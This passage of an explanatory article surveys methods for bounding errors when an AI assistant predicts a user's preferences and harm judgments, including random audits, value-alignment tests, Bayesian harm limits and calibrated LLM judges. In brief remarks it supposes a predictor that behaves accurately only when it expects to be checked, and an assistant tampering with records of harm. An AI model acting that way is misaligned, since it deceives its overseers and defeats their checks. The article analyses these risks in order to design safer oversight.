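- C expects it in both cases.
- D never expects it.

The assistant first considers renaming a file. All four experts predict no harm, so it goes ahead. It next considers deleting a file with no backup. A and C predict harm but B and D don't, so the assistant asks Ana. She expects harm, which eliminates B and D. A and C then disagree about a $500 transfer, so the assistant asks her again. She expects harm, which leaves only C. The assistant now predicts all her answers without asking, including her answer about selling $5,000 worth of shares, an action it has never seen.

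Every question to Ana eliminates at least one expert, so with k experts she answers at most k − 1 questions. The always-right expert is never eliminated, so the assistant never makes a prediction that contradicts this expert and therefore makes no mistakes, a guarantee that random testing can't provide.

This requires a good expert. Without C, the same sequence leaves only A after the first question. A classifies the $500 transfer as harmless, so the assistant makes the transfer without asking. It gets an answer only when it abstains, so it doesn't find out that it was wrong. Misspecification here leads to confident mistakes, as it did for the Bayesian method with two false candidates.

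If Ana wavers, a single mismatch can't eliminate an expert. In the version Arbital describes, each of 100 experts gives a probability. The learner predicts only when the experts who have done well so far agree to within ε. Otherwise it asks for the answer and rewards or penalises each expert accordingly. Bad experts lose influence over time, but this takes more questions than in the example.

According to Arbital, it is hard to prove that KWIK learning works for anything richer than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Linear predictors are easy to learn if there is no noise. If Ana's rating of an action is an exact weighted sum of 20 features, at most 20 suitably chosen ratings determine all the others. But even a single unknown cut-off can require many questions. Suppose she considers a $100 transfer harmless and a $300 transfer harmful, and the assistant knows only that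 her limit is somewhere in between. If the next requests are for $101, $102, $103 and so on, each could be the first one over her limit, so the assistant may have to ask 199 times. Random amounts would usually narrow the range much faster, but KWIK learning has to work for requests in any order.

If the class contained all 2^10,000 possible patterns of answers, some experts would always disagree, so the assistant would have to ask about every action in the pool. The class must therefore be narrow enough for its experts to agree about new actions, but still broad enough to include an expert who is right about them.

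### Checking decisions at random

The assistant could also keep asking questions after it starts work. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use constant feedback to keep robots safe when conditions change. The name is nearly the same as Jin and Egami's, but the method is different. It adjusts its conformal threshold q after every prediction:

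q_next = q + η · (miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the prediction set left out the true value and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, each miss raises the threshold by 0.09 and each success lowers it by 0.01, so the threshold settles where there is about one miss for every nine successes.

The events can come in any order, even one that an opponent picks. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the miss rate over any stretch of W predictions is at most α + (1 + η)/(ηW). With these settings, the limit is 21% over 100 predictions and 11.1% over 1,000. The bound gives no guarantee for any one prediction. The robot also needs to see the true value after each prediction and to have a fallback behaviour that is eventually safe.

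In a driving simulation, the researchers trained policies at speeds of 20–30 metres per second and tested them at up to 40. A car that switched to a cautious policy when the threshold rose lasted an average of 37.8 seconds in runs of at most 40 seconds, compared with 19.4 seconds for a car that used only the fast policy. The switching car was slower, averaging 23.9 metres per second against 35.1.

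Ana can't comment on everything her assistant does. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes that before each action, a system should have a tiny chance, perhaps 0.001%, of asking a person what to do. Whether or not it asks, it acts on its own prediction of what the person would say. The real answer can come much later, and its purpose is to give the system something definite to predict.

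One person can then oversee thousands of machines, and can spend hours on a decision that a machine makes in a second. Christiano suggests this may even be better than having a person approve each action, because a good prediction of someone's careful judgment can improve on their hurried judgment. A designer could test this by recording the circumstances of past decisions and checking whether the AI's prediction or a person's quick judgment is closer to the judgment reached after long deliberation.

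A very capable predictor might rarely need to consult the person, because it can learn from other evidence. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak predictor needs regular answers and may make mistakes that a person would catch, but it won't be pursuing different goals.

Random checks also give Ana a guarantee about the assistant's actual decisions, including any about shares. Suppose the assistant makes 200 decisions a day for 150 days and checks each one with probability 1%. Ana then answers about two questions a day, or about 300 in total. If no check finds a mistake, the error rate over all 30,000 decisions is below 1% at 95% confidence, the same bound she would get from 300 held-out test questions with no mistakes. This holds even if the mix of actions changes from day to day and the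 assistant keeps updating its predictor, as long as it makes each guess before randomly choosing whether to check. The guarantee covers decisions the assistant has already made, and applies to next month's only if they are similar.

Mathematically, the checked decisions are a validation set, which is another name for held-out questions. The coin tosses split the decisions into a checked sample and an unchecked remainder, and the usual theorem connects the two. But the sample now comes from real use. The guarantee only requires the checked and unchecked decisions to be alike, so the old pool and the training data can be completely different from the new decisions. Similar training data still helps to make the predictor accurate.

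Ana could check the assistant's answers by judging its reasons for them instead of answering the questions herself, as she would in an ordinary test. This could help with decisions too complicated for her to work through alone, but it would add the assumption that she is convinced only when the assistant's answer is the one she would have reached by careful thought.

In either form, the predictor must not be able to tell in advance when it will be checked, or it could be accurate only then. Gradual or sudden changes are also a problem. A predictor might do well until Ana's bank changes its procedures, and then get every transfer wrong. A test done before the change would not reveal this. Continued checks would, but if the assistant checks 1% of decisions, it makes 100 mistakes on average by the time it finds one.

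An average-case guarantee like this one doesn't protect against rare disasters. If one of the 30,000 decisions empties Ana's savings account, there is a 99% chance that it won't be checked. Even if it is checked, the assistant acts on its prediction without waiting for her reply. A limit of 1% allows 299 such decisions. Arbital makes a similar criticism of most statistical learning theory, including PAC learning, in settings where one wrong prediction can be catastrophic. The assistant could always wait for Ana before doing anything irreversible, provided it can tell which actions are irreversible.

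### Assuming that values have a simple structure

A short test can cover a huge number of actions if they all depend on a few underlying values. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design such a test, in which a few questions show whether a robot's behaviour fits a person's values.

Suppose Ana judges any action only by the minutes it saves and the files it loses, and she considers losing a file as bad as losing 30 minutes. Her assistant also weighs minutes against files, but at an unknown rate. She asks it whether it would lose a file to save 20 minutes, and whether it would lose one to save 40. If it answers no and then yes, it values a file at between 20 and 40 minutes. It will therefore agree with her about every trade below 20 minutes per file or above 40, however many such actions there are, including ones nobody has thought of.

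In general, the person's reward for a state s is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ(s), and the robot has its own weights w′. Let Φ(s, a) be the total of each feature that the person can expect over time after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, with later amounts counting for less. The robot is aligned if, for every state, every best action a and every worse action b,

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

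A few of these inequalities imply the rest, so the test only has to check those few. In one small grid world, a robot has to reach a green square, preferably by a short route, without entering water. Two questions about pairs of routes are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. One checks that it prefers reaching the green square to crossing more white squares, and the other that it prefers white squares to water.

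Brown and colleagues prove that such exact tests exist if the person and the robot use the same features and the robot is rational, meaning it always picks an action that is best by its own reward function. The tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards, its estimates of value or its preferences between courses of action. Seeing what the robot does in a few situations isn't enough for an exact test, because it might act differently the next time.

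These tests apply to one environment. A second theorem covers every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the available actions and their effects differ, and it doesn't require the reward to be linear in known features. It needs only two queries, but each requires the tester to build a special environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

Under these assumptions, a test for file deletions also covers selling shares, but only if the shared features capture everything about the sale that matters to Ana. If the sale might leave her with a tax bill and no feature represents taxes, the test can't show how the assistant weighs that risk. Rationality may also be too strong an assumption, since the language models that could define a slant rhyme but often failed to recognise one would have passed a test based on their definitions.

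The researchers also tried the idea in a driving simulator, where the test generator had to infer a person's values from comparisons between routes. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them used only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. With real people's comparisons, a pilot study produced a test that was 72% accurate.

### Bounding the harm from a single action

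A prior can supply a limit on the probability of harm from one particular action, which random sampling can't. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If only a few theories correctly predict harm, averaging all the estimates could hide their warning. Using the highest estimate is safe, because the correct theory's estimate can't be higher. To keep far-fetched theories from setting the limit, the method ignores those that the evidence has made implausible enough.

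If the true theory has prior probability P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ · P*, even if the data come in any order and from changing conditions. This is because, when the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior never increases on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

The method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of all theories down to and including it. Here α is a cut-off for plausibility, not a miss rate. If α is less than δ · P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. In that case,

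true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm according to any theory on the list,

and this holds for every action at every time.

Suppose the assistant has four theories about what happens if it sells Ana's shares, each with prior probability 1/4. After some data, they look like this:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Share of combined posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 100% |
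| 2 | 8% | 5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 95% | 0.5% |

For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/4, or 1.25%. With α = 1.2%, the list contains the first three theories, so the limit on the probability of harm is 40%, while the ordinary Bayesian average is 2.4%. An assistant that rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would sell the shares if it used the average, but refuse if it used the cautious limit.

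This guarantee is consistent with the earlier theorem about Ana and Bea, which ruled out useful conditional coverage without assumptions, because it assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has positive prior probability. The assistant also needs a rough lower bound on that probability. With 1,000 equally likely theories instead of four, α must be below 0.005%, and the most alarming theories are much harder to drop from the list. If the true theory is missing, every theory on the list may underestimate the harm.

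Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule for data that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The assistant finds the theory for which posterior probability times probability of harm is highest, and uses that theory's estimate of the probability of harm as the limit. The limit is valid after enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

The list can also protect against tampering with the evidence. "Ana suffers harm" and "someone records that Ana suffers harm" are different theories of what the data mean, but they make the same predictions while the records are accurate. If α is small enough, both are very likely to stay on the list until the first inaccurate record. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the assistant can avoid tampering.

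The rules were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. There were 1,024 possible descriptions of the payouts, all equally likely at first, and one of them was always true. Over 10,000 games, the rule with a very small α prevented nearly all explosions by refusing almost every arm, so the player won little. With α close to 1, it rarely refused, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and lower winnings. With 1,024 descriptions and δ = 0.05, the guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.005%, which is at the cautious end of this range.

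Beyond toy problems, it is usually too hard to compute exact posteriors or to find the plausible theory that predicts the most danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both. They leave open how to correct for the possibility that an agent learns to propose actions whose danger the networks underestimate.

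## How have these methods been used to elicit preferences?

An assistant that chooses for Ana only needs to know enough about her preferences to choose well. The same can be true of an auctioneer. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, because a left shoe may be worth little without the right one. With 20 items there are over a million bundles, so the auctioneer asks each bidder about a few of them and looks for the split of the items with the highest total value.

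### Elicitation as query learning

Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, connect this problem with query learning, a branch of learning theory in which the learner picks its own questions. Learning theorists call a question like "How much would you pay for this bundle?" a membership query. Query learning tries to identify a whole function, but an auctioneer only needs to find the best way to divide the items. In one example, a collector would pay $100 for all 20 items but at most $50 for any 19 of them, and a rival bidder would pay at most $50 for everything. No split is worth more than $100, so the auctioneer can give the collector the whole set. The auctioneer can establish this with 22 questions, one to each bidder about the full set and 20 to the collector about the sets with one item missing, whereas a complete description of both bidders'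 preferences could take over two million.

Learning a bidder's preferences exactly can also be much harder than learning them approximately. Blum and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Dana Angluin, in which a buyer will pay $1 for any bundle that includes a complete pair of shoes, and also for one secret bundle with a single shoe from each pair. With ten pairs, there are 1,024 possible secret bundles, and a learner has to try about 512 of them on average to find the right one. A predictor that ignores the secret bundle is wrong about only one of the 1,048,576 possible bundles, so it is almost always right if all bundles are equally likely to come up. But it fails if the auctioneer wants to sell exactly that bundle.

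The best split is sometimes easy to find even when one bidder's preferences are very complicated. If the second bidder values each of the n items separately, the auctioneer can ask for those n values, then ask the first bidder what they would buy at those prices. The answer gives the best split after n + 1 questions. But if each bidder has a list of wanted bundles, Blum and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with √n, even when both lists are short.

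Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, study preferences that depend on circumstances. Ana might prefer a cloud backup for work files but a local one for family photos. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records for each attribute which other attributes Ana's preference depends on and what she prefers in each case. The network is acyclic if these dependencies never form a loop. The learner asks Ana to compare two options that differ in a single attribute.

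For ten yes-or-no attributes, the class of all complete acyclic networks has a VC dimension of 1,023. Learning one of these networks exactly takes at least log₂(4/3) times the VC dimension, or about 425 answers. If each attribute can depend on at most one other, the proven lower bound on the VC dimension is only 19. Alanazi and colleagues give a nearly optimal algorithm for tree-shaped networks of this kind and adapt it to missing and wrong answers, under certain assumptions about how these occur.

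Exact learning requires the person's preferences to fit the model class. If Ana's preferences don't form a CP-net, the algorithm may still return one, and because it asks as few questions as possible, her answers may never contradict it. Likewise, the n + 1 questions in the auction find the best split only if one bidder values each item separately. The VC dimension is useful even if the preferences don't fit the model, because it also determines how many random comparisons an agnostic learner needs to get close to the best network in the class.

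Some query-learning algorithms also use equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed description is entirely correct and, if not, ask for a counterexample. Blum and colleagues call these unnatural for preference elicitation, since a bidder can hardly check a description of a million valuations. Testing the description on random questions is a practical substitute, and any question where the description is wrong serves as the counterexample.

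### Why random questions are unpopular

Surveys that ask people to compare options typically stop after about ten questions to avoid tiring them (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*). Choosing informative questions is natural when there are so few. Suppose Ana considers transfers harmful above some limit between $0 and $1,000. If each question halves the remaining range, ten answers determine the limit to within a dollar. Asking about ten random amounts instead leaves a range of about $167 on average.

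With more complicated models, the learner estimates how informative each question would be. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) does this for a model in which people rank options by utility plus random noise. The method uses attributes such as age and gender to choose the next person to ask, picking the one whose ranking should improve the estimates most. On simulated data and existing rankings of sushi, it could estimate a group's preferences more precisely than random selection for moderate sample sizes. The results depended on the criterion used to choose people, and a standard criterion that maximises the total information about the parameters did not always work well. All of these calculations assume that the utility model is correct.

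The standard bounds don't apply to answers to questions chosen to be informative, because those questions are not a random sample from the pool. Suppose Ana's limit is $200 for most transfers, but she never expects harm from paying her landlord, and the assistant asked ten questions, all about transfers to shops. The rule "harmful above $200" then fits all ten answers. The formula for a test with no errors would put the rule's error rate below 26%, but if 30% of the transfers in the pool are large payments to the landlord, the rule is wrong on 30% of the pool. More questions about shops would lower the calculated bound without correcting the rule.

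The error can also go the other way. If Ana wavers between $180 and $220, seven of the ten questions in the halving search fall in that range, so her answers would look very inconsistent even if such transfers are rare in the pool. Reweighting by density ratios could correct this if the assistant chose each question at random with known probabilities and gave every question in the pool some chance of being chosen. But most methods choose the highest-scoring question.

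The simple repair is a random hold-out: the assistant learns from whatever questions it likes and saves a few random ones for a held-out test. With 20 clean answers, the limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

One miss raises the limit to 21.6%. At the pace of the kidney studies, 20 questions take about three minutes. That is not much to ask of Ana, but adding them to a ten-question survey would triple its length. Even with 20 questions, the limit is far too high for an assistant that handles her savings.

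### Hold-out tasks in conjoint analysis

Market researchers have long used held-out questions to check their estimates of people's preferences. In conjoint analysis, they show people several versions of a product, such as phones with different prices, cameras and batteries, and ask which one they would choose. They use these choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to a person. They often leave a few choices, called hold-out tasks, out of the estimation and report the hit rate, which is the share of hold-out choices that the model predicts correctly.

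A hit rate by itself is not a guarantee. Respondents usually see only a few hold-out tasks, and getting all three predictions right for one person shows only that the error rate for that person is at most 63%. Researchers often give everyone the same tasks so that they can compare predicted and actual market shares. But if they pick those tasks by hand, the hit rate may not apply to other choices.

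Random hold-out tasks spread over many respondents give a much tighter limit. If 300 randomly chosen respondents each answer one random task and the model mispredicts 60 of the answers, its average error rate is at most 24.2% at 95% confidence. This is an average over people as well as tasks, so it may be enough for a sales forecast, but it doesn't limit the model's error rate for Ana in particular.

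### When do active questions beat random ones?

Keswani and colleagues asked whether informative questions still help when people's preferences are unstable, their answers are noisy, or the model fits them badly. Research on moral judgment suggests that these problems are often present. They cite, for example, the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that the moral status of an act isn't always a sum of separate weights, because the importance of one feature can depend on another.

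Researchers simulated people who compared pairs of cases described by 3 to 15 features. In the basic version, each person had a fixed weight for every feature, drawn at random between −1 and 1, and preferred the case with the higher weighted sum. A learning algorithm asked each person between 5 and 50 questions and fitted a weighted sum to the answers. The researchers measured how often the algorithm predicted the person's choices on 1,000 held-out comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

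They compared three ways of choosing the next question. One learner picks a pair at random. The other two each consider 1,000 random pairs. The boundary learner chooses the pair closest to a tie under its current weights, and the Bayesian learner chooses the pair whose answer should be most informative about the weights.

| Simulated person | Result |
|---|---|
| Stable weights, no noise | Both active learners beat random questions |
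| Weights change once, 5 features | The Bayesian learner often recovers and beats random questions |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Active learners often do no better than random questions, or worse |
| Decides by a small decision tree | Little difference; the Bayesian learner is slightly better with many features |
| A few features interact | Active learners can do better after 30 questions |
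| Uses many features the learner can't see | Little difference |
| Noisy answers, fixed weights | The Bayesian learner does better even with a lot of noise |
| Weights vary from question to question | Little difference unless the variation is small |

Some simulated people changed their weights by simplifying their decisions to a single feature, others went from one feature to all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian learner overtook random questions within about 10 questions of an early simplification, and within about 20 of a complete switch. With ten features and a later change, both active learners often did no better than random questions through the fiftieth question. Active learners use earlier answers to choose the next question, so outdated answers lead them to choose the wrong questions.

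A learner could address some of these problems by discarding the first few answers, giving recent ones more weight, or allowing features to interact. But Keswani and colleagues point out that most such changes require knowing beforehand what kind of problem to expect. They also note earlier findings that data from active learning are tied to the model that chose the questions and may be less useful for training a different one. If Ana's assistant later replaced its weighted sum with a decision tree, a random sample would be safer for training the tree.

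The simulations illustrate why a random hold-out is useful whichever learner the assistant chooses, but they don't establish how often real people behave in each of these ways. The researchers could rank the three learners only because they had 1,000 held-out comparisons for each simulated person. Ana would need two to three hours to answer that many. With 20 held-out comparisons, she could detect a very bad predictor but not reliably tell 85% accuracy from 90%.

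### Inferring objectives from decisions

Sometimes the evidence is a record of what people did. A ride-share company sees the routes its drivers take, and drivers may ignore a suggested route that looks bad to them. The company therefore wants routes that are good and that drivers also consider good. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, assume that each person picks the available decision x with the lowest perceived cost:

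f(θ, x) = θ₁ · f₁(x) + … + θ_d · f_d(x).

For a driver, f_i(x) is 1 if route x uses road i and 0 otherwise, and θ_i is how long the driver thinks road i takes. Inverse optimization infers θ from decisions. The standard approach finds the single θ that best explains everyone's decisions and recommends the decision that is optimal for that θ.

Lin and colleagues prove that the standard method can make very bad recommendations. In a version of their example with simplified prices, one litre of concentrate does the same job as ten litres of ordinary cleaner, and both cost $1 a litre. About 94% of people buy the concentrate for $1, but the rest misjudge the prices and buy ten litres of ordinary cleaner for $10. The method looks for prices that make all these purchases optimal, which happens only if the concentrate costs exactly ten times as much per litre. At those prices, every mixture of the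 two products is equally good, so the method recommends a random one. Its recommendation costs $5.50 on average, although almost everyone in the data spent only $1.

Conformal inverse optimization allows for a range of objectives:

1. Split the recorded decisions into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Use the training set to estimate a single objective, θ̄, by any method.
3. For each calibration decision, find the objective closest to θ̄ that would make this decision optimal, and record the angle between the two. The method uses angles because doubling every cost changes no decision.
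4. Choose a limit α from the sorted angles in the same way as a split conformal threshold. With 99 decisions and a target coverage γ of 90%, α is the 90th smallest angle.
5. For a new problem, consider every objective within α of θ̄, and recommend the decision whose highest cost under any of them is as low as possible.

In the cleaning example, with enough data, this leads to choosing the concentrate for every α between 0 and 90 degrees. An error in the price of the ordinary cleaner is multiplied by ten, so the worst case for ten litres of it is worse than for one litre of concentrate.

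### What the calibrated set guarantees

The coverage theorem states that

Pr[some objective in the set makes the next person's decision optimal] ≥ γ.

The proof uses the rank argument from split conformal prediction, with angles as the scores. Once everyone's angle is defined, this step needs only exchangeable decisions, so coverage holds even if people don't minimise any cost. But coverage only requires the set to contain an objective that would explain the next decision, which may not be the one the person had in mind. If each calibration decision comes from a different driver, the guarantee is also an average over drivers.

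Lin and colleagues also bound how far the coverage of a given set can be from γ. With 200 calibration decisions, their formula allows a gap of about 52 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. The Beta distribution used earlier for Ana's prediction sets is much more informative. For the same 200 decisions, a target of 90% and no ties, it gives the coverage a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

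A company cares more about the quality of its recommendations, which the paper measures in two ways. The actual optimality gap is how much more a recommendation costs than the best decision, on average, under the true θ. The perceived optimality gap is the same difference under the person's own θ. If the set covers every decision with certainty, Lin and colleagues state that

perceived gap ≤ (η + 2 − 2 cos 2α) · μ + η · μ_rec.

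Here η is the largest distance between two objectives that explain the same decision. μ measures how strongly the cost of people's own decisions depends on θ, and μ_rec does the same for the recommendations. The limit on the actual gap has a similar form but also includes σ, the largest allowed distance between the average person's θ and the true one.

The proof mistakenly uses 2 − 2 cos 2α, which is the square of the distance it needs. The correct distance is 2 sin α, so the printed limit is too low whenever α is below 30 degrees. At 10 degrees, the term should be 0.35 instead of 0.12. The theorem also requires 100% coverage, so it gives no limit on either gap for a set calibrated to 90%.

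The method did better than a single estimate in simulations of 1,000 people choosing routes through a small grid of roads and another 1,000 choosing which of ten items to pack within a weight limit. The simulated people misjudged each cost or value by a random factor between one half and two, plus some noise, and then made the best decision according to their estimates.

| Problem | Reduction in actual gap | Reduction in perceived gap |
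|---|---|---|
| Routes | 20–30% | 15–23% |
| Packing | 40–57% | 14–20% |

Coverage met its target with 50 calibration decisions, usually exceeding it, and came closer to the target with 100 or 200. The recommendations improved mostly as γ rose from 0 to 50%, then stayed about the same or got slightly worse. With only 160 decisions to split between training and calibration, the method had no advantage. Each robust recommendation took about half a second to compute, compared with a hundredth of a second for an ordinary one.

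These results depend on the simulated people having a cost for every road, adding the costs up correctly and picking the route with the lowest total. The limits on the gaps rely on the same assumption, and the limit on the actual gap also requires people's errors to roughly cancel out. If most drivers wrongly believe that a bridge is always jammed, their errors don't cancel out and the method can learn the mistake. A driver might also follow a habit instead of adding up costs, or care about how two roads combine. The company could still find road costs that make such a driver's route optimal, and the set could still have 90% coverage, but recommendations based on the set might not suit the driver.

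### Recommendations with a confidence level

Conformal prediction can also attach a confidence level to recommendations of films or books. Kagita, Pujari and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Conformal Recommender System*, start from a recommender that counts how often people watch one film after another. Their method scores how well each candidate film fits a person's viewing history, compares that score with the scores of films the person has watched, and recommends the candidates that fit well enough. They prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation stays below a level chosen in advance. Their earlier version had to repeat its calculations for every candidate. Setting aside calibration examples makes the new version much faster, with similar accuracy on benchmark datasets.

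This guarantee depends on exchangeability, so it can fail if a person's taste changes. The history also covers only films the person chose to watch, not a random sample from the catalogue, so good results on it don't guarantee good recommendations of films the person would never have picked.

### Robust questions within an assumed class

Vayanos and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in the worst case instead of on average. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features and begin with every set of weights that seems possible. Each answer rules some out. The method recommends the option with the highest guaranteed utility or the lowest worst-case regret. It chooses its questions to make this recommendation as good as possible.

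Suppose Ana needs a backup service, and the assistant scores three of them out of 10. The fast one gets 10 for speed and 0 for privacy, the private one gets 0 and 10, and the balanced one gets 4 and 4. Her utility is w · speed + (1 − w) · privacy, where w is between 0 and 1. Without asking any questions, the assistant should recommend the balanced service, which is worth 4 to her whatever w is. If it asks whether she prefers the fast service or the private one, the service she names is worth at least 5. Asking her to compare the fast service with the balanced one could leave the guarantee at 4, so the first question is better.

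The method allows some inconsistency but limits the total size of a person's mistakes, so an answer can contradict the weights only when two options are close. The researchers apply the method to choosing a housing policy in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and fewer than 23,000 homes had become available in the past year. The agency in charge would compare pairs of policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and ease of interpretation.

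The guarantee doesn't require probabilities for the weights, but it holds only if the weighted sum correctly describes the person's preferences. If Ana instead judges a service by its weaker score, the fast one and the private one are both worth 0 to her. She might name either when asked, and the assistant would then recommend a worthless service with a guarantee of 5. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani relax part of this assumption by letting users define some features themselves. The assistant might then have to find out what Ana means by a "sensitive" file, but only as precisely as the decision requires.

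### Lotteries that everyone accepts

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) is about decisions that need everyone's approval, such as whether to release an AI system. A lottery gives each option a probability, for example by sending 90% of requests to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one. The paper's algorithm proposes lotteries to people, who only say whether they accept each one. It either finds a lottery that everyone accepts or certifies that none exists.

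A group can sometimes agree on a lottery over options even when no single option is acceptable to everyone. In one example with three people and three options, each option is unacceptable to at least one person, but all three people accept a lottery that chooses the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%.

The method assumes that people accept a lottery if its expected utility reaches their personal minimum. Each person's acceptable lotteries then lie on one side of a flat boundary. The algorithm finds this boundary by asking about each option alone and then searching between an option they accept and one they reject. With three options and utilities in steps of 0.1, this takes about 17 questions per person. To save questions, the algorithm does this only for people who reject its current proposal. A randomised version needs to learn only a small fraction of the boundaries when there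 are very many people and few options. The number of questions still grows in proportion to the number of people for any correct algorithm.

If the assumption about expected utility is wrong, a certificate that no acceptable lottery exists is less reliable than a finding that one does. The organiser can check the final lottery without the assumption by asking everyone whether they accept it, but the certificate depends entirely on the inferred boundaries. People who dislike being subject to chance, or who accept some mixtures for reasons unrelated to expected utility, may not have a flat boundary, so the algorithm could rule out a lottery they would have accepted.

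### Use with real people

None of these papers reports a deployed system that gives real people a prior-free guarantee about their preferences, but the papers are a small part of the literature, and companies may use similar methods without publishing them. Keswani and colleagues cite one experiment with real participants, in which Johnston and colleagues used the robust method of Vayanos and colleagues to ask people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, how to prioritise COVID-19 patients. That method's worst-case guarantee depends on an assumed utility class. The closest common practice is the use of hold-out tasks in conjoint studies. Researchers could turn a hit rate on these tasks into a prior-free limit simply by drawing the tasks at random and applying the binomial formula.

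## Can a guarantee let a language model answer for the person?

None of the prior-free guarantees depends on how the predictor works. The assistant could therefore give a language model all its information about Ana and use the model to predict her answers. If the model also outputs a confidence for each prediction, the assistant can accept predictions above a cut-off and ask Ana the other questions. The cut-off is hard to choose because predictions with 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time.

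### Choosing the cut-off

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, solve this problem for language-model judges, which compare two pieces of text and pick the one people would prefer. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement α and a risk δ, then collects human choices for a random sample of pairs. The method finds a confidence cut-off λ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

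Pr[the judge agrees with the human choice | confidence ≥ λ] ≥ 1 − α.

Ana's assistant could do the same with 300 of her answers:

1. Write down a list of cut-offs, from strictest to most lenient, before looking at her answers.
2. At each cut-off, count the questions on which the model is confident enough and the mistakes it makes on them. Compute the exact binomial upper limit on its error rate.
3. Stop at the first cut-off where the limit is above α, and use the one before it.

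With α and δ both at 5%, the results might look like this:

| Cut-off | Questions above it | Mistakes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 160 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 230 | 7 | 5.6% |

The assistant chooses 0.85, so the model answers about two thirds of the pool and Ana answers the rest. At 0.80 the observed error rate is 3%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 5%.

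Testing several predictors on the same answers usually means dividing δ among them, but the fixed order makes that unnecessary here. The assistant can end up with a bad cut-off only if the first cut-off on the list with a true error rate above α passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. The list must start with a cut-off that enough questions exceed. With fewer than 59 questions, the upper limit on the error rate is above 5% even if there are no errors, and the search ends immediately.

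This guarantee limits mistakes as a share of the questions the model answers, whereas conformal prediction limits them as a share of all questions. But the 5% is still an average, so all the mistakes could be actions that the model labels harmless and Ana expects to cause harm. If the assistant acts only on predictions of "harmless", it should run the test on those predictions alone.

### What the judges achieved

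The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a bad measure makes the judge abstain more often. Jung and colleagues found that language models were overconfident, both in the probabilities they gave their answers and in the confidence they stated in words. They instead prompted the model five times, each time with five example choices from a different human rater, and averaged the results. For GPT-4-turbo on one set of chatbot answers, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to 10.

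The method is supposed to simulate five different people, but most of the improvement did not depend on the raters' actual choices. The gap still fell to 11 points when the researchers replaced those choices with coin tosses. The real choices helped more on a second dataset, of summaries, where the gap fell from 20 points to 8 with coin tosses and to 4 with the raters' choices.

To save money, Jung and colleagues arranged three judges in a cascade. A small model, Mistral-7B, judged each pair first. If it wasn't confident enough, the pair went to GPT-3.5, then to GPT-4-turbo, and if that model wasn't confident either, the system abstained. They set the cut-offs with 500 human-labelled pairs and δ = 10%, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. For summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the results were:

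| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cut-off at 90% confidence | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cut-off from the observed error rate | 58% | 48% |
| Cascade with tested cut-offs | 56% | 91% |

On real conversations with chatbots, the cascade reached a target of 85% agreement in 91% of runs. It judged 63% of the pairs and needed GPT-4-turbo for fewer than a fifth of those. All three models are long out of date, so the shares of pairs judged are of historical interest. The testing procedure would work the same way with a current model, which would probably abstain less.

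The cascade also met its targets in at least 90% of runs when the calibration and test pairs came from different chatbots, although the theorem doesn't cover this distribution shift.

For the summaries, the "human choice" was the majority choice of several raters, so the guarantee is about a typical rater. To get a guarantee about Ana, the assistant needs her own answers. It may also need a different measure of confidence, because the cascade tended to abstain when raters disagreed. On average, 90% of raters agreed with the majority on the pairs it judged, compared with 82% on the pairs it left out. Abstaining when people disagree makes sense for predicting a majority, but Ana may be quite certain about a question that divides everyone else.

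### Certifying a finished list of answers

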